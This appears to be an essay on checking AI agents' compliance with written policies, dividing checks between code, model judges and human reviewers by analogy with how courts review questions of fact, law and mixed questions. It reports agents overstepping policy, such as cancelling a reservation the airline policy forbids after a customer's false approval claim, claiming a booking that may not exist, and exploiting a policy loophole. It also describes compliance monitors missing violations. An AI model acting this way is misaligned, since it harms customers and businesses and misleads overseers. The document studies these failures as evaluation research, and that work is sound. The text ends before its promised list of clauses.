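# Dividing Policy Compliance Judgments Between Mechanical Checks and Model Judges

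## Agents under written policies and the two ways of checking them

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which are functions it can call to look up or change things in another system. Companies use agents to answer customers, book flights and issue refunds, and usually give them a *policy*, the written rules they must follow during the task. Following the policy is different from completing the task. *PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) notes that a flight-booking assistant can book the right trip and still break its policy, for instance by skipping the customer's confirmation before payment. In practice, either ordinary code or a second language model checks whether the agent's actions followed the policy, and people occasionally step in.

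### A cancellation the policy forbids

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) describes a case from a public benchmark in which a language model plays an airline customer. The customer asks the airline's agent to cancel a reservation and claims to have approval already. The booking is more than 24 hours old and no other ground for cancelling applies, so the agent should refuse. Instead, it calls the `cancel_reservation` tool. The tool accepts the call, the database records the cancellation, and the conversation ends politely.

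The airline policy comes from Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*. It lets the agent cancel if any one of four things is true:

- the customer booked within the last 24 hours;
- the airline has cancelled the flight;
- it is a business-class booking;
- the customer has travel insurance, and the insurance covers the reason for cancelling.

The agent must also first obtain the user id, the reservation id and the reason for cancelling, and it must hand the customer to a human colleague if the traveller has already flown any part of the trip. Each of these rules is a *clause*, a piece of the policy small enough to judge as kept or broken on its own.

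The tool carried out the forbidden cancellation because nobody had built the rule into it. The policy states that "The API does not check that cancellation rules are met" (the API is the interface through which the tools reach the booking system) and leaves that check to the agent. The tool cancels whichever reservation the agent names, so only the agent's reading of the policy in its prompt can prevent a forbidden cancellation.

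An *episode* is one conversation from the first message to the last. Its *trace* is the full record of every message, every tool call with its arguments, every tool result and every change of state. The trace matters because an agent's messages don't reliably show what it did. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that writes "Your flight has been booked" when the database may or may not contain a reservation. In the cancellation case, by contrast, the reservation really is cancelled and the conversation is pleasant, so a reader can find the problem only by comparing the tool call with the rule.

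### τ²-bench and final-state scoring

Most studies of this problem use τ²-bench or its predecessor τ-bench, so it helps to know what is inside. The airline domain has a database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, and the agent gets twelve tools, six that only read and six that write. A call to one of the writing tools is a *state-changing call* when it alters stored data, as a booking, a cancellation or a refund does. There are 50 airline tasks. The retail domain has 500 users, 1,000 orders and 115 tasks. (A third domain, telecom support, also gives the simulated customer tools, and Im left it out.)

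Both policies run to a few pages of plain English. The retail policy allows a cancellation only while the order's status is "pending", and only for one of two reasons, "no longer needed" or "ordered by mistake". The more detailed airline policy sets free baggage by membership level and cabin, forbids changing the flights on a basic economy ticket, and fixes compensation for a cancelled flight at $100 per passenger, but only for certain customers who ask for it. Many of the airline tasks, including the cancellation, are designed to tempt the agent to act when it should refuse.

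The benchmark grades these tasks mainly by *final-state scoring*. Each task's author writes down the correct actions, and after the episode a program compares the database with the state those actions would have produced. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) describes an airline or retail pass as two rule-based checks, one on the database and one on whether the agent gave the customer the required information. In the running case, the correct actions leave the database unchanged, but it now holds a cancellation, so the episode fails.

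That verdict is correct, and it was easy to reach once somebody had written the answer. A live airline has no such answer for its next customer, which is the main reason final-state scoring is confined to the laboratory. The method also checks only the end result, so it can miss a violation when an agent cancels a booking without asking for the reason and the booking happens to qualify. Im cites work by Rabinovich and colleagues on the airline domain, which found hidden policy violations of this general kind in 8 to 17% of state-changing calls, even where the final state was correct.

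The answer keys also have errors. According to Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for a cleaned version of the older τ-bench, only 26 of the 50 airline tasks survived review. Some of the discarded keys included cancellations that the policy forbids, so an agent that rightly refused would have failed. Sierra, the company that made the benchmark, has been repairing tasks too, and its *τ-Bench* repository lists more than 75 fixes in the current release, τ³-bench. Another case comes from Anthropic, whose model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy on a flight-booking task. It got the customer a better result but failed the test as written. Whether using a loophole counts as compliance depends on what the policy means, which can't be determined by comparing databases.

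### Code that reads the trace, and a model that reads it

A *mechanical check* is code that reads the trace and always returns the same verdict for the same input. It can be a few lines long, like the function on the *Evaluation* page of the documentation for any-agent, a software library from Mozilla.ai. That function goes through the recorded steps and reports whether the agent used a named tool.

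A useful check for the forbidden cancellation would find the `cancel_reservation` call, confirm that the result was not an error, and look up the reservation as it stood just before. Then it would compare the booking time with the clock and look at the flight status, cabin and insurance fields. If the booking is older than 24 hours, the airline has not cancelled, the cabin is not business and there is no insurance, the agent broke the clause. The check does not use the customer's claim about approval. If there is insurance, the code can't decide the case, because the answer depends on the customer's reason for cancelling, which is in the conversation in the customer's own words.

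A *model judge* is a language model asked to read a trace and decide whether the agent followed a clause or the whole policy. Im's main judge was gpt-4.1-mini, a small model from April 2025. It received the customer's background, the messages and the tool calls, with each tool result cut to 600 characters, and returned pass or fail with a reason. This main version did not receive the policy, so it had little to go on here beyond how the conversation went, and it passed the cancellation. Judges that did have the policy also passed most such episodes unless the model was much stronger.

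Im set a third evaluator beside these two, a rule called the "boundary evaluator" that compares whether the task called for a state change with whether one happened. It caught the cancellation without using a model. But whether the task called for a change comes from the benchmark's answer key. Somebody had already worked out that this customer was not entitled to cancel, and the code only had to detect that the agent did it anyway. Its success is therefore weaker evidence about how code compares with models than it seems. The check on booking time, cabin and insurance needs no answer key, so it would work on a customer nobody had planned for.

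Anthropic describes code-based graders as fast, cheap and reproducible, but brittle when a valid answer takes an unexpected form. It describes model-based graders as flexible, but variable from run to run and in need of calibration against people. It treats human graders as the gold standard, though they are slow and expensive. Mishra and colleagues wrote 20 rules for a simulated flight-booking agent and found that code could check 16 of them. The four they first gave to a model judge were about what the agent had conveyed in conversation, such as whether it had mentioned a premium option or obtained explicit confirmation.

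### Before the call or after it

Either kind of checker can serve as a gate or an evaluation. A *gate* runs before a state-changing call and can block it. An *evaluation* runs on the finished trace, after any changes, such as cancelling a reservation, have already been made.

Some evidence suggests that state-changing calls are the right ones to check. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, analysed τ-bench traces and estimated that each additional deviation in a state-changing action cuts the odds of success by up to 92% on airline tasks and up to 96% on retail tasks. For an agent that would otherwise succeed half the time, a 92% cut in the odds leaves about a 7% chance of success. Part of this effect comes from how the benchmark is scored, since a wrong state change alters the database that it compares. Still, a real airline would also have to undo those wrong changes.

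A gate has less information than an evaluation because it must decide before the episode ends. Its mistakes also affect the customer immediately, whereas an evaluation's mistakes produce a wrong score. In one of Im's retail episodes, the agent drafted a legitimate change to an order. The gate was a language model that read a digest containing only the first 800 characters of each message. The order's "pending" status began at character 950, so the digest omitted it. The gate rejected the draft five times because it found no confirmation of the status, and the customer's valid request was still blocked when the episode ended.

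Gates also cover only part of a policy. The airline agent must not offer compensation unless the customer asks, but it can break that rule by sending a message, which involves no state-changing call for a gate to intercept.

### Counting a checker's mistakes

Checkers err in two directions. A *false pass* is a verdict of compliant on an episode that broke the rule, like the judge's verdict on the cancellation. A *false fail* is a verdict of non-compliant on an episode that kept it, like the gate's on the retail order. To count them one needs verdicts to compare against, normally from people who have read the same traces. Here are invented counts for 100 episodes:

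| | Person: rule kept | Person: rule broken | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge: compliant** | 88 | 8 (false passes) | 96 |
| **Judge: non-compliant** | 2 (false fails) | 2 | 4 |
| **Total** | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The judge agrees with the person on 88 + 2 = 90 episodes but misses eight of the ten violations. A program that printed "compliant" for every episode would also agree with the person on 90.

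An error rate depends on its denominator. The eight false passes are 8% of all episodes but 80% of the violations. Im's false-pass and false-fail rates are shares of all episodes, since they and the agreement rate add up to one.

*Cohen's kappa* is a standard way to correct for agreement that comes cheap. It is

κ = (pₐ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₐ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement that two raters would reach by chance if each kept handing out verdicts at their usual rates. In the table the person says "kept" 90% of the time and the judge says "compliant" 96% of the time. By chance they would both say so in 0.90 × 0.96 = 0.864 of episodes, and both say the opposite in 0.10 × 0.04 = 0.004. That makes pₑ = 0.868, and κ = (0.90 − 0.868) / (1 − 0.868), or about 0.24. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give, which is also the score of the judge that always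 prints "compliant". Had half the episodes been violations, with five errors in each direction, agreement would still be 90% but kappa would be 0.8.

Kappa can be low while raw agreement is high when one verdict dominates. This happens with human raters too. Im and a colleague labelled 120 episodes for policy compliance and at first agreed on 65.0%, with a kappa of 0.317. After they met and settled on a clearer criterion, they relabelled every episode. Agreement rose to 74.2%, but kappa fell slightly, to 0.306, because both were now answering "compliant" more often. That raised chance agreement from about 0.49 to about 0.63, which offset the gain in raw agreement. A low kappa therefore doesn't prove that the raters are careless. Where violations are rare, it is probably more useful to ask for the raw counts of false passes and false fails, with kappa alongside.

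### Who should decide which part

"Did the agent comply?" combines several questions, and whether code or a model is the better checker may depend on which one is being asked. Some can be answered from records, such as when the customer booked. Logs can't settle whether the airline's confirmation rule applies to cancellations, because the wording of the rule is unclear. It covers "any actions that update the booking database", but its list of examples leaves out cancellations, while the matching list in the retail policy includes them. Other questions depend on how the policy applies to a particular case. Suppose a customer has insurance that covers health and weather reasons, and wants to cancel because a storm forecast has left them too anxious to fly. People can agree on what the customer wrote and what the policy says, and still disagree about whether this reason qualifies.

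Courts have long sorted disputes into questions of fact, questions of law and mixed questions, and they let different people decide each kind. We can treat an agent's policy similarly, asking for each clause which parts of the verdict code should decide, which should go to a model judge, and which need a person.

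## How courts divide questions of fact, law and application

When the losing side appeals a court's decision, the appeal judges have to decide how far to trust the first judge. The first judge watched the witnesses, while the appeal judges mostly work from a written record. American appeal courts divide the decision into parts and apply a *standard of review* to each, which is a rule about how wrong that part must look before they may replace it. A *question of law* is about what a rule means, a *question of fact* is about what happened, and a *mixed question* is about whether what happened satisfies the rule. Judges have disagreed for at least a century about how to review mixed questions.

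### A disputed vote in a bankruptcy

The leading modern case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *U. S. Bank N. A. v. Village at Lakeridge, LLC* (2018). Lakeridge, a company in bankruptcy, owed U.S. Bank more than $10 million and its parent company, MBP, $2.76 million. It wanted a court to approve a plan for reorganising its debts. The bank refused, so the plan could go ahead only if another class of creditors who stood to lose by it consented. MBP's consent didn't count because, as Lakeridge's owner, it was an "insider".

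Kathleen Bartlett, a member of MBP's board, then offered the $2.76 million claim to Robert Rabkin, a retired surgeon, for $5,000. Rabkin bought it and consented to the plan. He and Bartlett were in a romantic relationship, and the bank argued that this made him an insider too.

The Bankruptcy Code lists some kinds of insider, such as directors, officers and people in control of the company. The list begins with the word "includes", so courts have long treated it as open and added other kinds. To decide whether Rabkin was one of these unlisted insiders, the bankruptcy judge had to do three things.

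- **Choose the legal test.** The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court above the bankruptcy judge, counted someone as an unlisted insider on two conditions. The person's relationship with the debtor had to be about as close as those on the list, and the deal had to be at less than arm's length. Choosing this test is a question of law. Appeal judges review it *de novo*, which means they decide it again from the start and give the first judge's answer no weight.
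- **Find out who did what, when, where, how and why.** The judge found that Rabkin and Bartlett lived in separate homes and managed their money separately, and that Rabkin bought the claim as a speculative investment. These are questions of fact. Appeal judges review them for *clear error*, so they leave a finding alone unless they are firmly convinced it is mistaken.
- **Compare the facts with the test.** The judge concluded that the sale was at arm's length. Because the test had two conditions and both had to hold, that was enough to clear Rabkin, however close he was to Bartlett. This is the mixed question.

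Facts in this sense include things that a document couldn't record, such as Rabkin's motive, which the judge had to infer from testimony.

### Legal work and factual work

The two sides agreed on how to review the test and the findings, but not on how to review the comparison between them. The bank wanted de novo review because it thought judges had to develop norms and criteria before anyone could apply a standard as open as "arm's length." Lakeridge, supported by the federal government, answered that the issue depended closely on the details of one deal.

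Justice Elena Kagan wrote for a unanimous Court that each side had described a real kind of mixed question. Sometimes judges have to elaborate a broad standard to apply it, which produces principles useful in other cases. At other times they weigh evidence, decide whom to believe and sort through circumstances that are unlikely to recur. The standard of review therefore depends on whether answering the question takes "primarily legal or factual work". Appeals courts should usually decide the mainly legal questions de novo and defer on the mainly factual ones.

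The division reflects what each court is good at. A trial court hears all the witnesses and other evidence, so it knows the record better than anyone else will. An appeal court's rulings guide other courts, so its attention is most valuable where a ruling would clarify the law.

Kagan applied the rule by narrowing the question of whether Rabkin was an insider to whether he bought the claim at arm's length. The judge therefore had to decide whether Rabkin and MBP had dealt with each other as though they were strangers, which is "about as factual sounding as any mixed question gets". Kagan found that this required almost no legal work, since courts had used the phrase "arm's length" for decades without needing to elaborate it. A fresh decision about Rabkin would have given later courts very little guidance, so the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Ninth Circuit was right to review for clear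 error.

The appeal court could still overturn a clearly mistaken conclusion. If the bankruptcy judge had misunderstood what "arm's length" means, or had invented a new test for it, the appeal court could correct that de novo. It could also refine the standard if bankruptcy courts began to apply it inconsistently. But it could not take an ordinary finding that a particular deal was at arm's length and decide it again.

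Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by three other justices, agreed with the result but pointed out that it depended on a legal test the Court had not examined. An insider is normally someone so close to the company that nobody expects them to deal with it at arm's length. She did not see why one arm's-length sale should keep a person who otherwise resembles an insider from being treated as one. She suggested two other tests, one that compares the person only with the listed insiders and one that treats the deal as part of the evidence about the relationship. Either might have required more legal work and so a different standard of review.

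The same facts about Rabkin could have led to clear-error or de novo review, depending on how the Ninth Circuit had worded its test. This seems to me the most useful part of the case for anyone who both writes and applies rules.

### How wrong a decision must look

Besides de novo and clear-error review, American courts use two common standards. *Substantial-evidence review* applies mainly to findings by government agencies. *Abuse of discretion* applies to decisions the law leaves largely to the trial judge.

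| Standard | Typical use | When a reviewer may replace the decision |
|---|---|---|
| De novo | What a rule means | Whenever she would have decided differently |
| Clear error | A trial judge's findings of fact | When she is firmly convinced the finding is mistaken |
| Substantial evidence | An agency's findings of fact | When any reasonable decision-maker would have to reach the opposite finding |
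| Abuse of discretion | Rulings the law leaves to the judge's choice | When the judge ignored the governing principles or had no reasonable basis |

Suppose an appeal judge reads the record of Rabkin's purchase and thinks it slightly more likely than not that Bartlett was doing a favour for her partner. Under de novo review, she would reverse. Under clear-error review, she would let the finding stand, because a slight leaning is well short of what the cases call a "definite and firm conviction" of a mistake. With that conviction, she could reverse. Under substantial-evidence review, even a firm conviction might not be enough, since she would also have to conclude that no reasonable person could have seen the sale as an ordinary investment.

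The name "substantial evidence" is rather misleading. The standard requires more than a scintilla of evidence, but only as much as a reasonable mind might accept as adequate. A finding can meet it even when the evidence on the other side is stronger.

Abuse of discretion is the hardest of the four to define. The Court of Civil Appeals of Texas (2020) used it to review a trial judge's ruling on whether an expert's report was good enough. The court said that a judge abuses her discretion if she rules without reference to guiding rules or principles. Appeal judges may not substitute their own judgment for hers, and where the facts are disputed, it is enough that some of the conflicting evidence supports her ruling.

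The large difference among these standards is between de novo review and the rest, because only de novo review lets a second decision-maker act on a mere difference of opinion. *Not Shaken, Not Stirred*, an article by a senior federal appeal judge (Newman, 2026), recalls a 1990 case about penalties for improper court filings in which the Supreme Court applied abuse of discretion and called it "indistinguishable" from clear error. The difference between clear error and substantial evidence is also small, and the Court has described it as subtle.

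Reversal rates are a poor measure of how much the standard of review matters, because parties choose which cases to appeal and their lawyers know the standard when they choose. In an invented example, there are two groups of 1,000 decisions. In the first group, review is de novo, and 200 losers appeal and 60 win, a reversal rate of 30%. In the second group, review is for clear error, so lawyers talk most of their clients out of appealing. Only 50 appeal and 15 win, which is again 30%. The rates are the same, although the deferential standard has cut reversals by three quarters.

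How often an agency wins on review also depends on the quality of its original decisions. An agency that makes careless findings can lose often even under a very forgiving standard, and a careful one can win nearly always under de novo review. To isolate the effect of the standard, reviewers would have to apply each standard to the same random sample of decisions, which courts can't do with real litigants.

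### Weighing the evidence in Bufkin v. Collins

After *Lakeridge*, judges still had to work out which mixed questions are mainly factual. The U.S. Supreme Court's justices disagreed about this in *Bufkin v. Collins* (2025). When a veteran claims disability benefits, the Department of Veterans Affairs must give the veteran the benefit of the doubt if the evidence for and against the claim is in "approximate balance". Joshua Bufkin, an Air Force veteran, claimed benefits for post-traumatic stress disorder. One doctor diagnosed the disorder, two found that he didn't have it, and a fourth thought he did but said that other doctors might disagree.

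The department's appeals board favoured the second doctor's report and noted that the first doctor had not seen Bufkin's military or medical records. It concluded that the evidence was not in approximate balance and denied the claim. The Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims, a specialised court, then had to review that conclusion. Bufkin argued that the court should judge the balance of evidence for itself.

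Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven justices, divided the board's task into two steps. First, the board gives each piece of evidence a weight. Both parties agreed that this is fact-finding, which the veterans court reviews for clear error. Then the board considers all the evidence together and decides whether the evidence for and against the claim is roughly equal. Thomas accepted that this second step involves a legal standard, so it might be a mixed question. But it consists almost entirely of weighing medical opinions and judging credibility, so the majority held that clear-error review applies here too. Review would be de novo if the board had misunderstood the phrase "approximate balance" or had given the benefit of the doubt to the wrong party.

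Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, agreed that there were two steps but thought the second was mainly legal. She asked whether two doctors testifying for a veteran and two against would be enough for balance, even if one were the Nobel laureate who discovered the condition and the others had just left medical school. She also asked whether a doctor who examined the veteran counts the same as one who didn't. A court would need general rules to answer these questions, and in her view it would develop them case by case, as courts do with other broad standards.

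She also doubted that the usual reasons for deference applied. The appeals board is an appellate body, so it lacks the advantages of a trial judge who has watched the witnesses. The veterans court hears such cases all the time and may be better placed to judge the balance. Congress had also amended the statute in 2002 to make that court "take due account" of the benefit-of-the-doubt rule, after veterans' groups complained that it was deferring too much. Thomas replied that if Congress had wanted a new standard of review, it would have named one, as it did elsewhere in the same section.

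Leaving the statute aside, the two opinions differ mainly on whether decisions about balance will build up into useful rules. Jackson expected that they would. Thomas expected each one to depend on a particular set of doctors and symptoms and to give later courts little guidance. Under the *Lakeridge* rule, her prediction supports de novo review and his supports deference. Nobody can confirm either prediction just by reading the words "approximate balance". I find Jackson's point about the appeals board harder to answer, because one of the two reasons for deferring is that the first decision-maker saw more of the evidence.

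### Fuller review for constitutional rights

Bufkin's lawyers compared their case with *probable cause*, the standard the police must meet to carry out a search. The police have probable cause when the known facts would lead a reasonably prudent person to believe that a search will turn up contraband or evidence of a crime. Whether they have it depends heavily on details, such as what an officer saw and when, but appeal courts still review that question de novo.

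Thomas gave two reasons for the difference. First, probable cause comes from the Constitution, and the Court starts with a strong presumption that appeal judges will decide constitutional standards for themselves. Second, deciding probable cause takes more legal work, because judges have to say what a hypothetical reasonable person could have believed, and they develop that idea over many cases. The resulting consistent body of rulings helps police officers, who can usually tell before a search whether it will be lawful.

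*Lakeridge* had already noted the exception in a footnote, with other examples such as whether the First Amendment protects a particular form of expression and whether a suspect confessed voluntarily. In such cases appeal courts may review the whole mixed question afresh, even when answering it mostly involves "plunging into a factual record". According to the footnote, these courts mark out the limits of a constitutional standard case by case. This is the same guidance reason as before, but more is at stake if the limits are unclear.

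Jackson objected that the majority never explained why the amount of deference should depend on whether a standard comes from a statute or the Constitution. Her objection has some force, because the need for consistent rules can justify de novo review in any field where people have to plan around the answer, and many statutes govern such fields. Still, the exception shows that a question can depend heavily on facts and yet go to the second decision-maker, if people need a settled answer badly enough.

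### When a statute decides the standard

A legislature can also settle the matter itself. Nobody disputed the facts in *Urias-Orellana v. Bondi*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in March 2026. Douglas Urias-Orellana testified that a hitman had shot two of his half-brothers and vowed to kill the rest of the family. He moved his wife and child around El Salvador several times, and men threatened him and demanded money. The family left for the United States and applied for asylum, which required them to show "persecution" or a well-founded fear of it.

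The immigration judge believed Urias-Orellana but ruled against him. Under the local appeal court's rule, death threats amount to past persecution only when they are menacing enough to cause "significant actual suffering or harm", and the judge concluded that these threats were not. The judge also found too little to support a fear of future persecution, since the danger had mostly returned when he went back to his home town or nearby areas. The family did not challenge the rule about threats. The remaining question was whether the undisputed facts met that rule, and the family argued that the appeal court should decide it afresh.

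A unanimous Court disagreed, in an opinion by Jackson, who had argued for de novo review in *Bufkin* a year earlier. The immigration statute makes an agency's "findings of fact" conclusive unless any reasonable adjudicator would have to conclude the opposite. Jackson concluded that Congress meant substantial-evidence review to cover the whole determination of persecution, including applying the legal test to the facts, although "findings of fact" might not seem to include that step when read alone. She reasoned that the Court had already deferred to an agency on the whole question in 1992, under an earlier version of the law. When Congress rewrote the law in 1996, it used language close to the Court's, and its other changes mostly narrowed judicial review.

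She also gave the practical reason that deciding whether someone is a refugee depends mainly on findings about what happened to that person. An immigration judge who accepts the person's whole story is still making a finding of fact. But the government agreed that courts would review de novo a pure question about the legal standard, such as what "persecution" means.

Before this ruling, five of the federal appeal courts the opinion cites reviewed the persecution decision as a whole for substantial evidence. Six others said that they separated the facts from the legal conclusions and reviewed the conclusions de novo. The U.S. Supreme Court observed that even those six were "not always careful" about the separation and sometimes deferred on everything, citing decisions from the same six courts. Since experienced judges did not always follow a separation they had announced as their own rule,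 it is probably unwise to assume that a decision-maker will keep questions apart just because somebody has told it to.

The case also shows that a label such as "question of law" can depend on what the label is used for. Two years earlier, in *Wilkinson v. Garland*, the Court had treated another mixed question in immigration law as a question of law. Newman regards some of the language in that case as hard to reconcile with *Lakeridge*. *Urias-Orellana* resolves most of this difficulty. *Wilkinson* was about whether a court could hear the appeal, and Jackson explained that the answer does not determine how much deference the court must then give.

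### Canada's version

Canadian courts make the same three-way division but treat the mixed question differently. The Supreme Court of Canada gave the standard definitions in *Southam* (1997), a competition case about newspapers. Questions of law are about what the correct legal test is, questions of fact are about what happened between the parties, and mixed questions are about whether the facts satisfy the test.

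*Southam* also shows how to find an error of law inside a mixed question. Suppose the correct test requires a judge to consider four factors, and she recites all four but considers only three. She has in effect applied a different test, so an appeal court can correct this as an error of law, even though she stated the rule correctly.

In *Housen v Nikolaisen* (2002), the Supreme Court of Canada based the modern standards of review on these definitions. A passenger was hurt in a car accident on a rural road, and the trial judge held the local municipality partly liable for failing to post warning signs. The appeal court overturned the finding of negligence, and a majority of the Supreme Court restored it. The majority's reasons for deferring to trial judges resemble Kagan's. A trial judge has spent days or even months with the evidence, while an appeal court has a narrower view, focused on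 the particular rulings that the parties challenge.

Alexi's *What is the standard of review on a finding of fact?* includes an Alberta court's summary of the resulting rules. Appeal judges review questions of law for correctness, which works like de novo review. They overturn a finding of fact only for a "palpable and overriding error". The same deference applies to mixed questions of fact and law, unless the trial judge clearly went wrong in principle when stating or applying the legal standard. That may count as an error of law, which appeal judges can correct freely.

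To find an error "palpable", an appeal court must be able to identify the flaw and explain why it is one, according to Mondaq's *Defending Your Damage Award on Appeal*. A general sense that the evidence points the other way is not enough. The Canadian standard therefore requires a flaw that the reviewer can show to other people, whereas the American "firm conviction" describes the reviewer's state of mind.

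Canadian and American courts would often reach the same result. A Canadian court would probably have left the finding about Rabkin's purchase alone, and an American court would correct a judge who had silently dropped a factor from the test. But an American court first asks whether answering each mixed question is mainly legal or mainly factual work, while a Canadian court starts from deference and looks for a separable error of principle. I think the Canadian method is easier to carry out because nobody has to estimate the proportions of law and fact. It does require the first judge to give reasons full enough to show whether a factor was dropped.

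### Whether there is a real line

Critics have long complained that judges cannot draw these distinctions consistently, and Newman collects some examples from the Supreme Court. In 1925 the Court treated a finding on a mixed question as conclusive unless it could separate out a mistake of law. In 1937 it let judges substitute their own view for a tax board's. By 1943 it conceded that any general rule for tax cases would depend largely on the attitude with which a court approached the case. Newman counts four approaches in the case law: de novo review of the whole, clear-error review of the whole, separate review of the parts, and the *Lakeridge* approach of asking which kind of work predominates.

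Newman's deeper objection is to the *Lakeridge* rule itself. He argues that deciding how a legal standard applies to the facts is a legal task, however many facts a judge has to find, because each application gives a broad phrase a more particular meaning. A ruling that Rabkin's purchase was at arm's length slightly clarifies what "arm's length" means, even if no court ever cites it. Newman still insists that the legal and factual questions within a mixed question are distinct. He doesn't take his argument far enough to suggest that law and fact differ only in degree, with every application adding something to the rule and some adding more than others.

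Some questions don't fit the division between fact and law even before anyone applies a rule. Proctor (2024), in the *Notre Dame Law Review*, discusses "legislative facts", general facts that courts may use to formulate a legal rule, such as whether people commonly possess butterfly knives for lawful purposes. This is a question about the world, and witnesses could give evidence on it. But the answer can shape a rule for everybody, so there is a case for treating it like law, and courts have found such questions unusually hard to classify.

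The usual reply is that the division doesn't need to describe a difference in kind. In 1985 the Supreme Court acknowledged that choosing the label is sometimes "as much a matter of allocation as it is of analysis", meaning that judges first ask who is better placed to decide and then name the question accordingly. This is reasonable, because a difference of degree is enough to divide up work as long as the cases at either end are clear, and they usually are. For example, the court that heard Rabkin and Bartlett is clearly the one to decide whether they lived together, while the meaning of "insider" belongs with a court whose answer will bind others.

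The reply works less well for intermediate questions, where the first decision-maker knows the evidence best but people also need a general rule. Probable cause is one such question, and approximate balance is another if Jackson is right. For these, the question of who is better placed has two answers, and a court has to decide which advantage matters more.

Newman suggests that courts may be choosing who decides a question by how much they care about producing a clear rule. On this view, they review probable cause de novo because the police need guidance. They mostly leave negligence to juries because no rule more exact than "reasonable care under the circumstances" would be useful for everyone who might injure someone else. He says that some initial research supports this pattern and that it deserves more study.

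Before he became a judge, Oliver Wendell Holmes thought that a judge could in principle give the jury a separate instruction for every version of the facts it might find. Each instruction would state the legal result, so the jury would only have to decide what happened. Francis Bohlen, a scholar of injury law, answered in 1924 that the possible combinations of circumstances are innumerable, so a court can at most announce broad principles and let the jury work out what they require. Holmes's method does work when few facts can be disputed and each has a definite answer. Some clauses of an airline's cancellation policy, such as the 24-hour limit, meet those conditions, but others require as much judgment as negligence does.

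## Sorting the clauses of a policy by the kind of question they raise

An airline policy mixes rules that code can check with rules that need judgment, sometimes within one sentence, so anyone setting up a compliance check has to sort the policy clause by clause. Im also recommends this, after trying to judge compliance with the whole policy at once, and advises turning each clause into a test on individual events in the trace and separating whatever remains open to interpretation.

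Three questions are enough to sort most clauses. The first is whether two competent readers would write the same test for the clause. The second is whether the trace records the necessary facts in typed fields or only in conversation. The third is whether applying the clause means checking a threshold or list, or weighing considerations.

### Three questions about each clause

Two programmers checking the clause "The booking was made within the last 24 hrs" would both subtract the booking time from the current time, but one might accept a booking exactly 24 hours old and the other might not. They might also take the current time at different moments, such as the customer's first message or the cancellation call. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) lists this clause among 15 ambiguities in the airline policy, all visible in the text before anyone looked at an agent's behaviour.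 Its audit checks whether each clause covers the situation at all, deals with edge cases, and combines clearly with other clauses, and whether it relies on something unstated.

Some ambiguities matter much more than others. Whether a 24-hour limit includes a cancellation at exactly 24 hours rarely matters, because hardly anyone cancels then. But a "business flight" could mean any reservation now in business class, or only one originally booked there. The policy lets customers change cabin on any reservation they haven't started flying, so if the current cabin counts, a basic economy customer with no ground for cancelling could pay for an upgrade, cancel, and collect a refund.

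An easy way to find such problems is to give the clause to two people separately, ask each to write down what would violate it, and try both versions on the same few awkward reservations. For some clauses they will write a question for a reader instead of a line of code, which is fine as long as both questions are about the same thing.

A *typed field* is a slot in a record that accepts one kind of value, such as a time, a number or an item from a short list. The reservation record has typed fields for the booking time, cabin and insurance. These fields matter most when what the customer says is wrong. SASY's *Tau2 Airline Benchmark*, a demonstration page for a policy-enforcement tool, describes one task in which the customer claims to have booked this morning, but the record shows the booking was made 13 days ago. In another, the customer lies about having insurance. Code can handle both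 cases correctly by reading the record, without judging whether the customer is honest.

Other facts exist only in the conversation. The agent must obtain the customer's reason for cancelling, but *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) lists a reservation id as the `cancel_reservation` tool's only argument, so the reason never reaches a typed field. Adding a field for it would only partly help, because the policy's categories are "change of plan, airline cancelled flight, or other reasons", and health and weather, which the insurance covers, would both fall under "other reasons".

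Whether a field can serve as evidence also depends on who writes it. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) discusses a credit agent that must not set `customer_consent_logged` to true without explicit consent. Looking up that field in the database can't confirm that the customer consented, because the agent writes the field itself. Rhodes accepts a field as evidence only if the surrounding system produces it and the agent cannot write to it.

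The question about thresholds and weighing comes from the legal distinction between *rules* and *standards*. The content of a rule is fixed before anyone acts, as with a limit of five passengers per reservation, while the content of a standard is decided when somebody judges particular conduct, as with the ban on "subjective recommendations or comments". Whether a clause is a rule or a standard has little to do with how hard it is to apply. The free baggage allowance is a rule that depends on three membership levels and three cabins, so it is tedious to work out by hand but trivial for code. An agent that tells a customer "you'd be much happier in business class" has obviously given a subjective recommendation, but a person or model still has to read the message to recognize it.

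### Five places a clause can go

| Same test? | Where the facts are | How the clause applies | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Typed fields | Threshold or list | Code |
| Yes | One is in conversation | Threshold or list | A model extracts that fact, then code |
| Yes | Either | Weighing | A model judge |
| Yes | Either | Weighing, where a mistake is costly or nobody has tested the judge | A person |
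| No | Either | Unsettled | The policy's owner, who rules on the meaning |

After the owner has ruled, the clause goes through the questions again. Often it then turns out to be a matter for code.

In the least familiar of these arrangements, a model extracts one fact and hands it to code. Bhat, Chanda and colleagues (2026) give an example in *interwhen*, a system that checks an agent's steps while it works. The retail policy requires the refund for a cancelled order to go back to the original source of payment. The tool call already includes the refund target as an argument, and a model finds the payment source in the trace. Code then tests whether the two are equal, so the model never judges whether the agent complied.

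This narrows what the model can get wrong. Bhat and colleagues checked 398 values that a small model had extracted from users' messages and found no errors, which is still consistent with a true error rate of up to about 0.75%. The values were also details that people tend to state outright, such as account identifiers, phone numbers and countries. A customer's reason for cancelling a holiday is likely to be harder to extract.

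Designers must also decide what happens when the model finds nothing. In interwhen, the check abstains and the agent carries on. Rhodes's procedure sends the clause to a judge when a record lacks a necessary field. Rhodes's choice seems better for a cancellation that the airline would struggle to undo.

It can be hard to tell whether a difficult question should go to a human reviewer or to the policy's owner. The *Lakeridge* test, which is whether the answer would guide later cases, helps decide. The owner should settle once whether a "business flight" includes an upgraded one, because that question will come up again in the same form. A model judge or a human reviewer can decide whether an anxious customer's storm forecast counts as a weather reason, because the answer depends on what that customer wrote and would settle few other cases.

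### Eleven clauses of the airline policy

The clauses below are shortened from the policy that Barres and colleagues published. Cao raised many of the questions listed in the column on meaning.

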